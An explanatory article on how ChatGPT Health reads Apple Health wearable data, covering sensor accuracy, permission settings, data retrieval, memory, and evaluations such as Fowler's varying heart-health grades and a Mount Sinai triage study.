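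Heart rate variability is much harder to measure than heart rate, because small timing errors matter. Suppose the true variability is 20 milliseconds, and the watch adds a random error with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds to each gap between beats. Over a minute the errors largely cancel, so the average heart rate hardly changes. But independent errors add to the spread of the gaps, so the watch would report a variability of √(20² + 20²), or about 28 milliseconds, which is 41 percent too high. If the true variability were 80 milliseconds, the same error would produce a reading of about 82, only 3 percent too high.

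Accurate heart rate readings don't prove that heart rate variability readings are accurate. Apple's 2026 study did not test variability or any overnight readings, and independent evidence is limited. *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, a review of research on wearable light sensors, found 160 studies of pulse rate but only 19 of heart rate variability, which had 887 participants in total.

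The number also changes for many ordinary reasons, including sleep, alcohol, illness and the time of day. If ChatGPT finds one low reading, a late night is as plausible an explanation as work stress, and ChatGPT may not be able to tell them apart from the data.

### Sleep stages

The reference method for measuring sleep is polysomnography, in which a laboratory records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity overnight. A watch records none of these. It can usually detect whether someone is asleep, but it has to infer the sleep stage from indirect signs.

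Zych describes sleep tracking in the Dublin review as moderately accurate. Total sleep time was generally close to the laboratory result, but sleep stages differed more, particularly at the boundary between lighter sleep and REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Errors varied more in people with sleep disorders or irregular schedules. The summary includes no percentages for individual stages.

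The watch can measure total sleep correctly but get the stages wrong. If it mislabels 30 minutes of light sleep as REM during a seven-hour night, the total is still seven hours, but REM rises from, say, 80 minutes to 110. ChatGPT therefore has much better data for answering whether someone sleeps less on work nights than whether they got enough REM sleep last night.

Errors in sleep data may be worst for people with sleep problems, who have the most reason to ask about it. Someone with insomnia can lie awake without moving for an hour, and a wrist sensor may count that as sleep. If the person remembers being awake, their own account may be more reliable than the chart.

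### When trends are more reliable than single values

A reading can be wrong and still be useful for tracking change. Each reading combines the true value, a fairly steady error, and a random error. When someone compares two of their own readings, the steady error cancels out. If a watch always puts VO2 max 6 units too low, a rise from 50 to 53 appears as a rise from 44 to 47, which is still the correct gain of 3.

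For some metrics, the error may be a constant percentage. If a watch always overstates energy by 28 percent and a ride takes 20 percent more energy than the last one, the watch will still show a 20 percent increase, though it will overstate the difference in kilocalories.

Averaging reduces random error. If a daily resting heart rate typically varies by 4 beats per minute for no important reason, the average of seven independent days varies by 4 ÷ √7, or about 1.5 beats. A change of 3 beats between two weekly averages is therefore better evidence of a real change than the same difference between Monday and Tuesday.

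Lepley and colleagues found stronger support for following some trends within one person than for relying on exact values, but this does not apply to every metric. Lambe and colleagues knew of no independent test of whether Apple Watch VO2 max estimates stay consistent over time. The errors could plausibly cancel out when a person compares their own estimates over time, but nobody has shown that they do.

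The method fails when the steady error changes, as it can when someone gets a new watch. When the columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer asked ChatGPT for a ten-year heart rate chart, it showed resting heart rate swinging sharply with each new Apple Watch. Apple responded that it keeps improving its measurements. Those improvements can look like a change in the person's health.

Settings can have the same effect. The developer who commented on the5krunner's review compared heart rate variability from two watches over the same period. The older watch averaged 59.5 milliseconds with its default checks and 82.5 with AFib History on. That feature, meant for people with an irregular heart rhythm, makes the watch check far more often. The new Ultra 4's overnight readings averaged 84.5. Switching from the older watch to the Ultra 4 would therefore show a 42 percent rise with the default checks,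 or about 2 percent with AFib History already on, without any change in the person's heart. This is one person's data, but it shows how large a false trend can be.

A software update can change how the same watch calculates a metric, which is harder to notice than a switch to a new watch. Changes in how someone wears or moves with the watch also affect its readings. If a person wears a watch only for workouts in January and all day in February, their average heart rate will drop sharply because the February average includes hours of sitting. A parent who starts pushing a stroller may walk more than before but have fewer steps counted.

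Changes in the body can also make a watch's estimates wrong, even when it measures the underlying signal correctly. Some heart medications lower the heart rate during exercise, so a watch might report better fitness soon after a person starts taking one.

It helps to check whether a trend began with a new watch, a major update or a change in routine. If it did, the user can tell ChatGPT and ask it to compare only readings from the same device. Someone about to replace a watch can wear both for a few days and compare the readings. A gradual trend over several months on one watch, worn the same way, is much better evidence of a real change.

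### Missing scores and figures that don't match

Wearable companies often combine several readings into one score, such as Oura's readiness score, WHOOP's recovery score, and Garmin's Body Battery. Each company uses its own formula, and HealthKit's fixed set of data types has no general category for these scores, so they may not reach ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published a list of which scores are missing for each app.

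ChatGPT may still receive some of the readings behind a score, such as heart rate and sleep duration, but it cannot reproduce the score without the company's formula and the user's baseline. If a user asks for their recovery score and ChatGPT calculates a number, that number is ChatGPT's own estimate, even if it uses the same scale as WHOOP. A user who wants to discuss the original score can type it into the chat or upload a screenshot.

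Apple has introduced its own score, Readiness, on the Series 12 and Ultra 4. It rates the wearer from 0 to 10 based on recent activity, sleep and overnight readings. According to the5krunner, it needs seven nights of at least four hours' sleep to establish a baseline, and it depends heavily on overnight heart rate variability, which Apple's accuracy study did not cover. OpenAI's help page does not mention Readiness, so ChatGPT may not be able to read it, even though Apple makes both the score and Apple Health.

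Two apps can use the same name for different calculations. For heart rate variability, companies choose between two common formulas. Apple Health uses the standard deviation of the gaps between heartbeats, while the other formula, RMSSD, is based on the difference between each gap and the next. If five gaps last 960, 980, 1,000, 1,020 and 1,040 milliseconds, the standard deviation is about 32 milliseconds and the RMSSD is 20. Both are correct, but someone comparing them could wrongly conclude that one device was faulty.

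Exercise apps also differ in how they measure a workout. Strava can leave out the time a cyclist spends at traffic lights. For a 20-kilometer ride that takes an hour, including ten minutes of stops, the average speed is 24 kilometers per hour without the stops and 20 with them. Strava and an Apple Watch may also each estimate the calories burned and get different results.

Step counts can differ between apps because of how Apple Health ranks overlapping sources. If an Oura user also carries an iPhone, the daily total in Apple Health may not match the total in the Oura app, even when every reading has transferred correctly.

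Users who compare ChatGPT's figure with the one in Apple Health can also check the original app, such as Oura. If only the original app's figure differs, the difference probably arose before the data reached ChatGPT.

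## How ChatGPT uses the data in an answer

ChatGPT can use connected health data in any conversation where the data seem relevant and the user's permission setting allows it. Since September 14, 2026, new connections have by default let ChatGPT read the data without asking each time. OpenAI documents the permission settings, the sources ChatGPT can draw on and the rules for memory. The company has not published how ChatGPT determines relevance, which readings it retrieves for a question or how it weighs one source against another, so any account of those steps is partly inference.

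The 25-minute walk that ChatGPT recommends after a missed workout in OpenAI's July announcement is a good example to follow from start to finish. Suppose the user had typed, "What should I do for exercise tonight?" (This wording is invented.)

### Whether health data are relevant

ChatGPT Health is a plugin, which connects ChatGPT to an outside service or data source. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request, so the user does not have to mention Apple Health. The data is clearly relevant to the question about tonight's exercise, because a good answer depends on the person's recent activity.

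*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), a paper on an AI system that combines wearable data with medical records, sorts people's questions into four groups: general health knowledge, personal data, wellness advice and symptoms. ChatGPT can explain what REM sleep is without personal data, but needs them to work out how long someone slept last week. It is less clear whether questions about advice and symptoms require personal data. For example, "Why am I so tired?" might call for a month of sleep data or a list of medications, or for neither if the user has just mentioned having a newborn.

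Health data can also be relevant in conversations about other topics. If someone is planning a hiking trip, for example, the distances they have walked recently are a guide to how far they can comfortably go in a day.

If ChatGPT overlooks the data, the user can add "@Health" to the message. In July, OpenAI described this as a way to ask explicitly for health context, but it says on its current help page only that this makes ChatGPT more likely to use the data. OpenAI does not describe it as a way around the permission setting, so someone who has chosen "Always ask" should still expect a permission prompt.

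There is no matching command to keep health data out of a reply, but a user can open a temporary chat, which ChatGPT leaves out of the chat history. Since August 27, users have been able to choose at the start whether a temporary chat is personalized. By default it is not, and it does not use plugins, memory or custom instructions (the standing guidance a user can write for ChatGPT). Someone who asks about last night's sleep in a non-personalized chat will get a general answer, even with Apple Health connected and every permission on.

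### Whether ChatGPT may use them

In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected data to personalize a response. The user could allow this once or always, and choosing "always" turned off later prompts. On September 14, OpenAI changed the default for new connections, which now follow the user's general setting for plugins. That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it.

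Under that default setting, ChatGPT can use connected health information when relevant "without asking for permission each time", according to the September release note. It can therefore read someone's sleep or heart rate data without asking first, even if that person has never opened the settings. The exception is sensitive actions, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* is less clear about whether reading health data counts as low-risk. It defines the setting only as automatic approval of low-risk actions, and includes sharing sensitive health information among the actions that may need extra review.

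This table combines the general definitions with the September note.

| Permission setting | Reading connected health data | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks before making changes |
| Allow read actions | Does not ask | Asks before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions (default) | Does not ask when the data are relevant | Takes low-risk actions; may ask about or refuse riskier ones |
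| Allow all actions | Does not ask | Takes supported actions without asking; OpenAI marks this as elevated risk |

The general plugin setting does not include "Allow all actions", so a new health connection cannot inherit it. The user has to select it for ChatGPT Health specifically.

However, a permission setting that the user chose for another purpose can also apply to a new connection. For example, if someone chose "Allow read actions" so that ChatGPT could search their email without interruptions and later connects Apple Health, ChatGPT can read their health data without asking too. They can set ChatGPT Health to "Always ask" under Settings > Plugins > Health without changing their other plugins.

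OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70 percent of users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their health data without asking each time. This figure is different from the 70 percent of health conversations that led to the July redesign. The users' choice is reasonable evidence that most did not want repeated prompts, although choosing "always" is also the quickest way to get rid of an interruption. Up to 30 percent had not made that choice, and new users who share their preference now have to find the setting themselves.

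The prompt also told people that their health data were about to influence an answer. Without it, a user who asks for dinner ideas may not realize that a lab result affected the suggestions.

People who connected between July and mid-September may want to check their setting, because the release note applied the change only to new connections. OpenAI's help page repeated that limit in early November, but the current page no longer mentions it. Disconnecting and reconnecting Apple Health may count as a new connection.

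OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that the permission setting controls when ChatGPT asks for permission but doesn't limit which data it can access. The synced data stays on OpenAI's systems even when the setting is "Always ask". To stop ChatGPT from reading new heart rate data, the user has to turn off that category in the iPhone's settings or disconnect Apple Health.

### Which data ChatGPT retrieves

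ChatGPT now needs information about the user's recent exercise. It almost certainly does not load their whole Apple Health history, because a language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). According to *HiMe* (2026), a paper on a health assistant that people can run on their own hardware, long-term wearable records are too large to fit in that window. For heart rate alone, one reading every five minutes comes to 288 a day and about 105,000 a year.

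Other health assistants avoid this by letting the model request a small selection of the data. *Bloom* (2025) describes a research app for coaching in which the model specifies a type of data, a date and a level of detail (day, week or month). HealthKit then supplies combined figures, which the model receives as text with a description of their source.

*RubricsTree* (2026) describes a process with more steps, in which the model works out which tools the question requires, retrieves specific metrics for a specific period, and checks whether they are enough for a sound answer. If not, it retrieves more data. For example, after retrieving a blood glucose reading, the model may find that it also needs fasting insulin to calculate insulin resistance.

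ChatGPT probably does something similar, since it has the same limit and also gets the data through a plugin. However, *Bloom*'s query runs on the iPhone, while ChatGPT can use the synced copy.

Which data ChatGPT retrieves can change its advice. If a user asks what exercise to do tonight, it would make sense for ChatGPT to look at workouts and daily activity from the past week or two. Someone who had spent the afternoon moving furniture would appear to have rested if ChatGPT retrieved only workouts, and today's step count alone would not show whether a quiet day was unusual.

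Dates can also cause errors. In the work on *Bloom*, language models were unreliable at date arithmetic, so the app also accepts phrases such as "last week". Newer models may be better at this, but "last week" is still ambiguous. On a Sunday, it could mean the past seven days or the calendar week before. Users can avoid this ambiguity by typing the dates.

An assistant can also retrieve data too often. GPTCoach, an earlier coaching system, used its model to check before every response whether to add health data. According to *Bloom*, this caused many unnecessary queries and much slower replies. ChatGPT has a similar trade-off, which may be one reason it sometimes answers a health question without consulting the connected data.

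### What else goes into the answer

Apple Health data alone would not fully explain the recommendation in OpenAI's example. The data includes only workouts that the user did and a device or app recorded. To conclude that the user missed one, ChatGPT has to compare the record with something else, such as a training plan they mentioned, a goal it remembers or a habit of exercising on Tuesdays. OpenAI does not specify which. The conclusion could also be wrong, because the user may have exercised but forgotten to start their watch.

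ChatGPT can take several other kinds of information into account:

- **The conversation.** The user might mention a sore knee or having only half an hour free.
- **Medical records.** A recent operation could make a walk a better choice than a run. A prescription for a drug that lowers the heart rate could explain why the user's usual heart rate target is now hard to reach.
- **The health profile.** A condition such as arthritis could make one kind of exercise a better choice than another.
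- **Memory and custom instructions.** These may include long-term goals, such as preparing for a charity run, and preferences, such as a dislike of gyms.
- **The time of day.** OpenAI improved ChatGPT's use of local time on August 21, so it has less excuse for suggesting an after-dinner walk at breakfast.
- **Other plugins.** An OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, for *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, that users can combine health data with other connected apps in a conversation. A connected calendar could show that the evening is free.

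These sources can contradict each other. For example, ChatGPT may remember an ankle injury that the user now describes as healed. OpenAI has not published which source takes priority. It advises users to tell ChatGPT when something changes and to check important details against the original source. What the user says now is usually the best evidence of how their ankle feels, but a lab report is better evidence of a cholesterol level than anyone's memory of it.

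When a user corrects the health profile in a chat, ChatGPT displays a confirmation once it has saved the change. If no confirmation appears, ChatGPT may use the correction for the rest of that conversation but still have the old entry in the profile in later conversations.

### The reply

Once ChatGPT has this information, it can make a specific suggestion, such as a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner instead of a full workout. A record of a quiet day and a missed workout is a good reason to suggest light exercise, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its description why 25 minutes would be better than 20 or 30.

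With GPT-6, which OpenAI introduced in ordinary chats in October, ChatGPT can start answering while it is still using tools and add more findings later. The opening lines of a health answer could therefore be general advice that ChatGPT wrote before retrieving any data, so it is worth waiting for the full reply before acting on them.

It can be hard to tell which data ChatGPT used in an answer. A list called Sources sometimes appears below a personalized response. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails as examples of what the list can contain, but does not mention Apple Health data. OpenAI also warns that the list may not include every factor. A user can ask ChatGPT which metrics and dates it relied on, but its account could also be wrong, so the user needs to compare a figure or two with Apple Health.

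### Explanations and updates without a typed question

When a user selects a chart, metric or record in the Health tab, ChatGPT's explanation may include an interactive chart of the data over time. ChatGPT can tell from the selection which data the user is interested in, but not why. Someone looking at a drop in cycling distance might be worried about their fitness, or might want to know when they last rode to work. The user can give the reason in a follow-up question, along with anything the chart doesn't show, such as that their bike was broken.

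ChatGPT can also send an unprompted update about a new trend in the user's Apple Health data. OpenAI has not published which metrics ChatGPT monitors, or how large or long-lasting a change must be to trigger an update.

Those choices determine how many updates would be false alarms. Suppose a person's resting heart rate varies randomly around a constant average, and their weekly averages have the standard deviation of about 1.5 beats per minute calculated earlier. The difference between two weekly averages has a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the variation is normally distributed, consecutive weeks will differ by more than 3 beats about 16 percent of the time. An assistant that reported every such change would send about eight updates a year to someone whose underlying heart rate had not changed. With a threshold of 5 beats, it would send about one a year, but it would miss smaller real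 changes.

Even a large and lasting change can have a harmless cause, such as a new watch that measures differently. An update would be more useful if ChatGPT asked whether anything had changed instead of presenting the trend as a fact about the person's health.

OpenAI does not explain how proactive updates interact with the permission setting. Someone who chose "Always ask" might expect ChatGPT not to use the data until they approve a request, but ChatGPT would have to analyze the data first to detect a trend. The help page doesn't describe a separate switch for these updates.

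### What ChatGPT remembers afterwards

When memory is on, ChatGPT can save memories from a conversation that uses health data and use them to personalize later conversations. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions that they are trying to sleep better because they start work early. ChatGPT can then use that goal when the user later asks about their sleep or daily routine.

ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data. For example, a year of short nights recorded in Apple Health will not by itself produce a memory that the user sleeps badly. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's general rule for connected apps, which lets ChatGPT remember relevant information it accesses unless the app or source restricts this.

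Health figures can still enter ChatGPT's memory indirectly. If ChatGPT tells a user that they averaged five hours and 50 minutes of sleep in November, that figure becomes part of the conversation. OpenAI's privacy notice states that chats using connected accounts can create memories, and it makes no exception for measurements that ChatGPT quotes.

ChatGPT also updates memory between conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced its 2026 memory system, describes a background process that combines information from many chats and revises it over time. For example, a memory that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that they went. The same process could detect that the date of a charity run has passed, but it could not determine from the date alone whether an injured ankle had healed.

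Synced Apple Health data are a better source than ChatGPT's memory for current measurements. A remembered average of 7,400 steps a day may be wrong a few months later, while Apple Health will have newer readings. Memory is more useful for things a sensor cannot record, such as why someone wants to exercise or which activities they hate.

Users can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but does not delete the original source. To remove a saved memory completely, users must delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other source that contains it.

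Temporary chats create no memories, even when the user has chosen a personalized one that can read health data. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular conversation and can create memories. Turning memory off does not disconnect Apple Health, so ChatGPT can still use last week's step count in an answer, but the user may have to explain their goals again.

### An invented example: two days without steps

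Suppose a user normally averages 7,400 steps a day. Last week, Apple Health recorded 35,700 steps in total, with no data for two of the seven days. The user asks ChatGPT whether they have become less active. There are two simple ways to calculate the daily average:

- Dividing by all seven days gives 35,700 ÷ 7 = 5,100 steps, a fall of 31 percent.
- Dividing by the five recorded days gives 35,700 ÷ 5 = 7,140 steps, a fall of 3.5 percent.

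The first result looks like a substantial drop. The user appears to be 2,300 steps a day short, which is 23 minutes of walking at 100 steps a minute. ChatGPT might reasonably suggest a daily walk much like the one in OpenAI's example. The second result is only 260 steps below normal, or less than three minutes of walking. Choe and Kang found an average error of about 8 percent in Apple Watch step counts, and the difference is well within that, so ChatGPT would have no reason to suggest a change.

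Dividing by seven counts the two missing days as having no steps, which is unlikely for someone who normally takes thousands. Dividing by five assumes they were like the other days, which may also be wrong. A normal week for this user is 7 × 7,400 = 51,800 steps. To reach that, they would need to have taken 16,100 on the missing days, or 8,050 on each, which is plausible if they went out without their phone. If they were ill in bed and took only 500 steps on each of those days, their true average for the week was about 5,240, and their activity did fall by 29 percent.

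It also matters which days are missing. Suppose the user usually averages 7,000 steps on weekdays and 8,400 on weekend days, or 7,400 over the whole week. If the data for Saturday and Sunday are missing, the recorded average of 7,140 should be compared with the usual weekday average. It is 2 percent higher than that, even though it is lower than the usual average for the whole week.

ChatGPT can detect the gap only if it retrieves daily figures or a count of the days with data, because a weekly average of 5,100 would not show that anything was missing. A check on whether the data are sufficient, like the one in *RubricsTree*, would help here.

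A careful assistant would point out the gap and ask about it before giving advice: "I have your steps for the past seven days except Saturday and Sunday. Did you have your phone or watch with you, and were those normal days?" OpenAI trains its models to ask for missing context, but how reliably they do so needs testing.

The best response depends on the answer:

- If the user left their devices at home on a normal weekend, ChatGPT can compare the five recorded days with earlier weekdays and tell them that little has changed.
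- If they were ill, their activity did fall, but advice to make up the lost steps could be harmful. ChatGPT should ask how they feel now.
- If they had a device with them and were active, the readings may not have reached ChatGPT. The user can look up those two days in Apple Health and give ChatGPT the totals.

If the user cannot remember, ChatGPT can still tell them that the five recorded days were close to normal and that it does not have enough data to judge the whole week.

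## How good the answers are

In the best-known test of ChatGPT Health with real Apple Watch data, ChatGPT graded the same man's heart health anywhere from F to B. The test dates from January 2026, and OpenAI has since changed the feature and the models behind it. Research on other systems suggests that language models handle wearable data much better when they can run code. Most of the evidence on ChatGPT's medical judgment, including a widely reported study of its emergency advice, doesn't involve wearable data.

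### One person's Apple Watch data, graded repeatedly

Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post columnist whose account appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer, connected a decade of Apple Health data to ChatGPT and first asked for recommendations and warning signs. ChatGPT suggested that he talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, and congratulated him on his sleep and activity.

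He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and got an F. When he questioned it, ChatGPT apologized, said the grade was a blunt reading based only on device data, and offered a more useful score if he also connected his medical records. He did, and ChatGPT then gave his cardiovascular health a D.

Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F. He considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless". The analysis relied heavily on VO2 max, which Apple Watch tends to underestimate in fit people, and on heart rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main factor. ChatGPT had access to Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol by then. Fowler's doctor ordered a new blood test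 that ChatGPT had not suggested, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease.

When Fowler repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. ChatGPT sometimes failed to retain his age and gender between conversations, and sometimes left his recent blood tests out of its analysis. OpenAI said it could not reproduce such large swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently each time, and that it was working on making answers more stable before the wider release.

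An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose ChatGPT scores someone out of 100 on five measures: 40 for VO2 max, 50 for heart rate variability, 80 for activity, 85 for cholesterol and 90 for blood pressure. On a common US school scale, below 60 is an F, the 60s are a D, the 70s a C and the 80s a B.

- With equal weights, the average is 69, a D.
- With 40 percent of the weight on VO2 max, 30 percent on heart rate variability and 10 percent on each of the others, it is 56.5, an F.
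- Without VO2 max and heart rate variability, it is 85, a B.

Shifting the weights of the measures by a few percentage points would change the average by only a point or two. A swing from F to B is easier to explain if ChatGPT left some data out of some answers, as Fowler noticed with his blood tests.

ChatGPT also had to invent the grading scale, because Fowler had not specified what an A meant. He had better results with narrower requests that could be answered from his data, such as charts and a question about how his activity changed after he had children. His experience is good evidence that the January version could not reliably grade overall health, but it is little evidence of whether the current version can compare two months of step counts.

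Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, also gave varying grades, but over a narrower range. It gave Fowler a C at first, then grades between C and B− when he repeated the question.

Other early users were more positive. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasted Fowler's account with a favorable one from Amy Gleason, a federal health official whose daughter has a rare disease and had used the feature. In the July announcement, OpenAI quoted an early user who had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline to share with a physical therapist. OpenAI chose that testimonial, which is about organizing records, a different task from judging someone's fitness.

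Users of the current version can repeat Fowler's check by asking the same question in several new chats. If the conclusions differ, none of them deserves much confidence. Matching answers are more reassuring, but ChatGPT could make the same mistake every time.

### Why running code helps

A language model can analyze wearable data either by reading the numbers as text and writing an answer, or by writing a short program that a computer runs on the data.

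Reading works well for a single value, such as last night's sleep. It becomes less reliable with more data because the model has to find and keep track of each number. If a model handles each daily value correctly 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of handling 30 days without a mistake is 0.999³⁰, or about 97 percent. For 500 days, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. A program averages 500 numbers as reliably as 30.

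If the model selects the wrong dates or counts days without data as zero steps, the program will calculate a precise but misleading average. The model also has to interpret the result.

*Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024) introduced PHIA, an agent from a team that included Google researchers. PHIA writes code, searches the web and works in several steps, so it can look at one result before deciding what to calculate next. The team compared it with a model that reasoned about the numbers as text and with one that wrote code but did not work as an agent. Nineteen people spent 650 hours evaluating more than 6,000 responses, and PHIA performed better than both alternatives. The objective questions used simulated wearable data, which may be tidier than a real person's Apple Health history.

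*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, that uses data from 200 real people. It has 4,084 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. A model receives up to 500 days of one person's daily figures, details such as age and sex and, where relevant, blood test results. The 16 wearable metrics include steps, active calories, resting heart rate, heart rate variability, VO2 max and sleep, so they overlap heavily with Apple Health.

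The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, tested 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 72.9 percent, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 60.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.2 percent, and random guessing would score 10 percent. These are the results when the models read the data as text. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the data in other forms, and also let it run programs in the Python language:

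| What GPT-5.4 received | All questions | Calculating from the data | Interpreting health | One metric | Several metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of text | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| A text table (CSV) | 51.5% | 46.2% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| A chart of each metric | 36.6% | 25.9% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 39.8% |
| Rows of text and Python | 71.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% | 63.8% | 76.5% |

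Using Python raised the score by 28 points on calculation questions but by less than 5 on health interpretation. It helped most with questions about several metrics, such as which two change together most closely, because these need many calculations. Whether evening runs affect sleep is a question of this kind.

Charts gave the worst results. This suggests that connecting Apple Health works better than uploading a screenshot of one of its graphs, at least when the answer depends on exact values. Newer models may read charts better than GPT-5.4.

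Lee and colleagues also found that models sometimes rely on general knowledge instead of the person's data. When GPT-5.4 judged how strongly two metrics were related, it scored 63.2 percent on pairs with an obvious connection, such as steps and active calories. It scored only 15.0 percent on equally strong relationships that it had to find in the data, such as the one between resting heart rate and stress. The second figure is imprecise because there were few such questions, but it suggests that an answer can sound personal while mostly describing people in general.

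Even with Python, GPT-5.4 got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. But the researchers designed the questions to be difficult, and many everyday questions about steps or sleep are easier. The study didn't test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI released with newer models in July. OpenAI told Fowler in January that ChatGPT Health had custom code to organize and contextualize health data, but that doesn't show whether ChatGPT runs a calculation for each question.

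### What tests of wearable data leave out

Useful fitness advice takes more than a correct calculation. Google's later system, described in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, divides the work among an agent that analyzes the data, one that interprets them using medical knowledge, and one that acts as a health coach. A system could do the first job well and the last one badly, for example by correctly calculating that someone's running has slowed and then recommending harder training when they need rest.

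Most tests cover only data analysis. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed eight benchmarks that involve self-tracked health data. Of the 27,801 questions that could be sorted by type, about 87 percent were for a value, total, average or trend, such as the distance someone ran last month. With comparisons and correlations included, data analysis made up 99.5 percent. The other 0.5 percent were requests for advice, questions about data quality and requests for help with setting up tracking.

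A high score on these benchmarks would therefore be good evidence that ChatGPT can add up last week's steps, but little evidence about whether the 25-minute walk in OpenAI's announcement was good advice.

The few questions about data quality had a similar gap. They typically tested whether the model could identify missing or wrong readings, but not whether it accounted for them in its next calculation. A model could pass by identifying two days without step data, even if it then counted them as days without walking.

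Only two of the eight benchmarks collected data from real users for the test. Some of the questions were also faulty, such as "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?" *WearableQA*, which uses real data, came out after Mirhosseini and Sefidgar had finished their search, so they did not review it. Some of its health questions are about recommendations, but a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model would ask about an injury before suggesting a run.

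### The study of emergency advice

The most widely reported study of ChatGPT Health is about triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai ran their test on January 9–11, 2026, within days of the first release. Nature Medicine published the study in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai describes it as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

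The study used typed descriptions of fictional patients, not Apple Health data. The researchers told ChatGPT to base its answer only on the message. They logged the model as a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. Fowler was using ChatGPT Health in the same month, so the same model may have graded his heart.

The main test used 60 case descriptions in 16 variations each, for 960 responses. For each one, ChatGPT had to choose one of four levels of urgency and could not ask questions first. The variations changed the patient's race and gender, and sometimes added an obstacle to getting care or a remark that could sway the choice. Each medical scenario came in two versions, one with only symptoms and history, and one that added clinical data such as lab results, vital signs and examination findings.

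Half of the cases had a single correct answer. The results for those cases were:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct overall | With clinical data | Without clinical data | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 65.6% | 4.7% | 64.8% | Not possible |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
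| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 43.8% | 53.1% | Not possible | 51.6% |

News reports focused on the last row, where ChatGPT gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses. All 64 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

The researchers also tested four emergencies with more obvious signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, the error rate was 33 of 192, or about 17 percent. The 51.6 percent error rate is therefore evidence of a serious weakness in two particular cases, not an estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in general.

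Extra data did not always help. In the diabetes scenario, ChatGPT chose emergency care every time when it had only the symptoms, but it underestimated the urgency in 5 of 16 responses when it also had clinical data. In some of those explanations, it called the patient's vital signs reassuring. Apple Health data could plausibly have a similar effect if a normal heart rate made a worrying symptom seem less serious. Someone with chest pain or trouble breathing should not wait for ChatGPT to interpret their watch data.

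ChatGPT also showed its notice about crisis support inconsistently. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the notice appeared in all 16 conversations without clinical data and in none of the 16 with clinical data. In another, it appeared more often when the clinical data were included.

According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that OpenAI continually updates the model. The first point is reasonable, since few people tell ChatGPT not to ask questions. The updates mean that the error rates may be out of date, but only a new test could show whether the model still makes the asthma error.

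### How the answer format changes the results

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined OpenAI's first point by testing other models, because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia.

In one experiment, researchers wrote an asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times as a multiple-choice question and 25 times as an open-ended one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of its 25 multiple-choice responses, but in all 25 open-ended ones. Two Google models showed the same pattern, while two Anthropic models correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

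They then ran the original 60 cases on six models: the same four from Google and Anthropic, plus GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. With the original prompts, 81.8 percent of the answers were acceptable. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0 percent on the same 60 cases in Ramaswamy's data, so its overall triage performance was close to that of the leading general models.

The format again made a large difference on the four emergency cases, but in the opposite direction. The models underestimated the urgency in 16.7 percent of responses to the original prompts. They did so in 50.0 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and in 20.8 percent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter.

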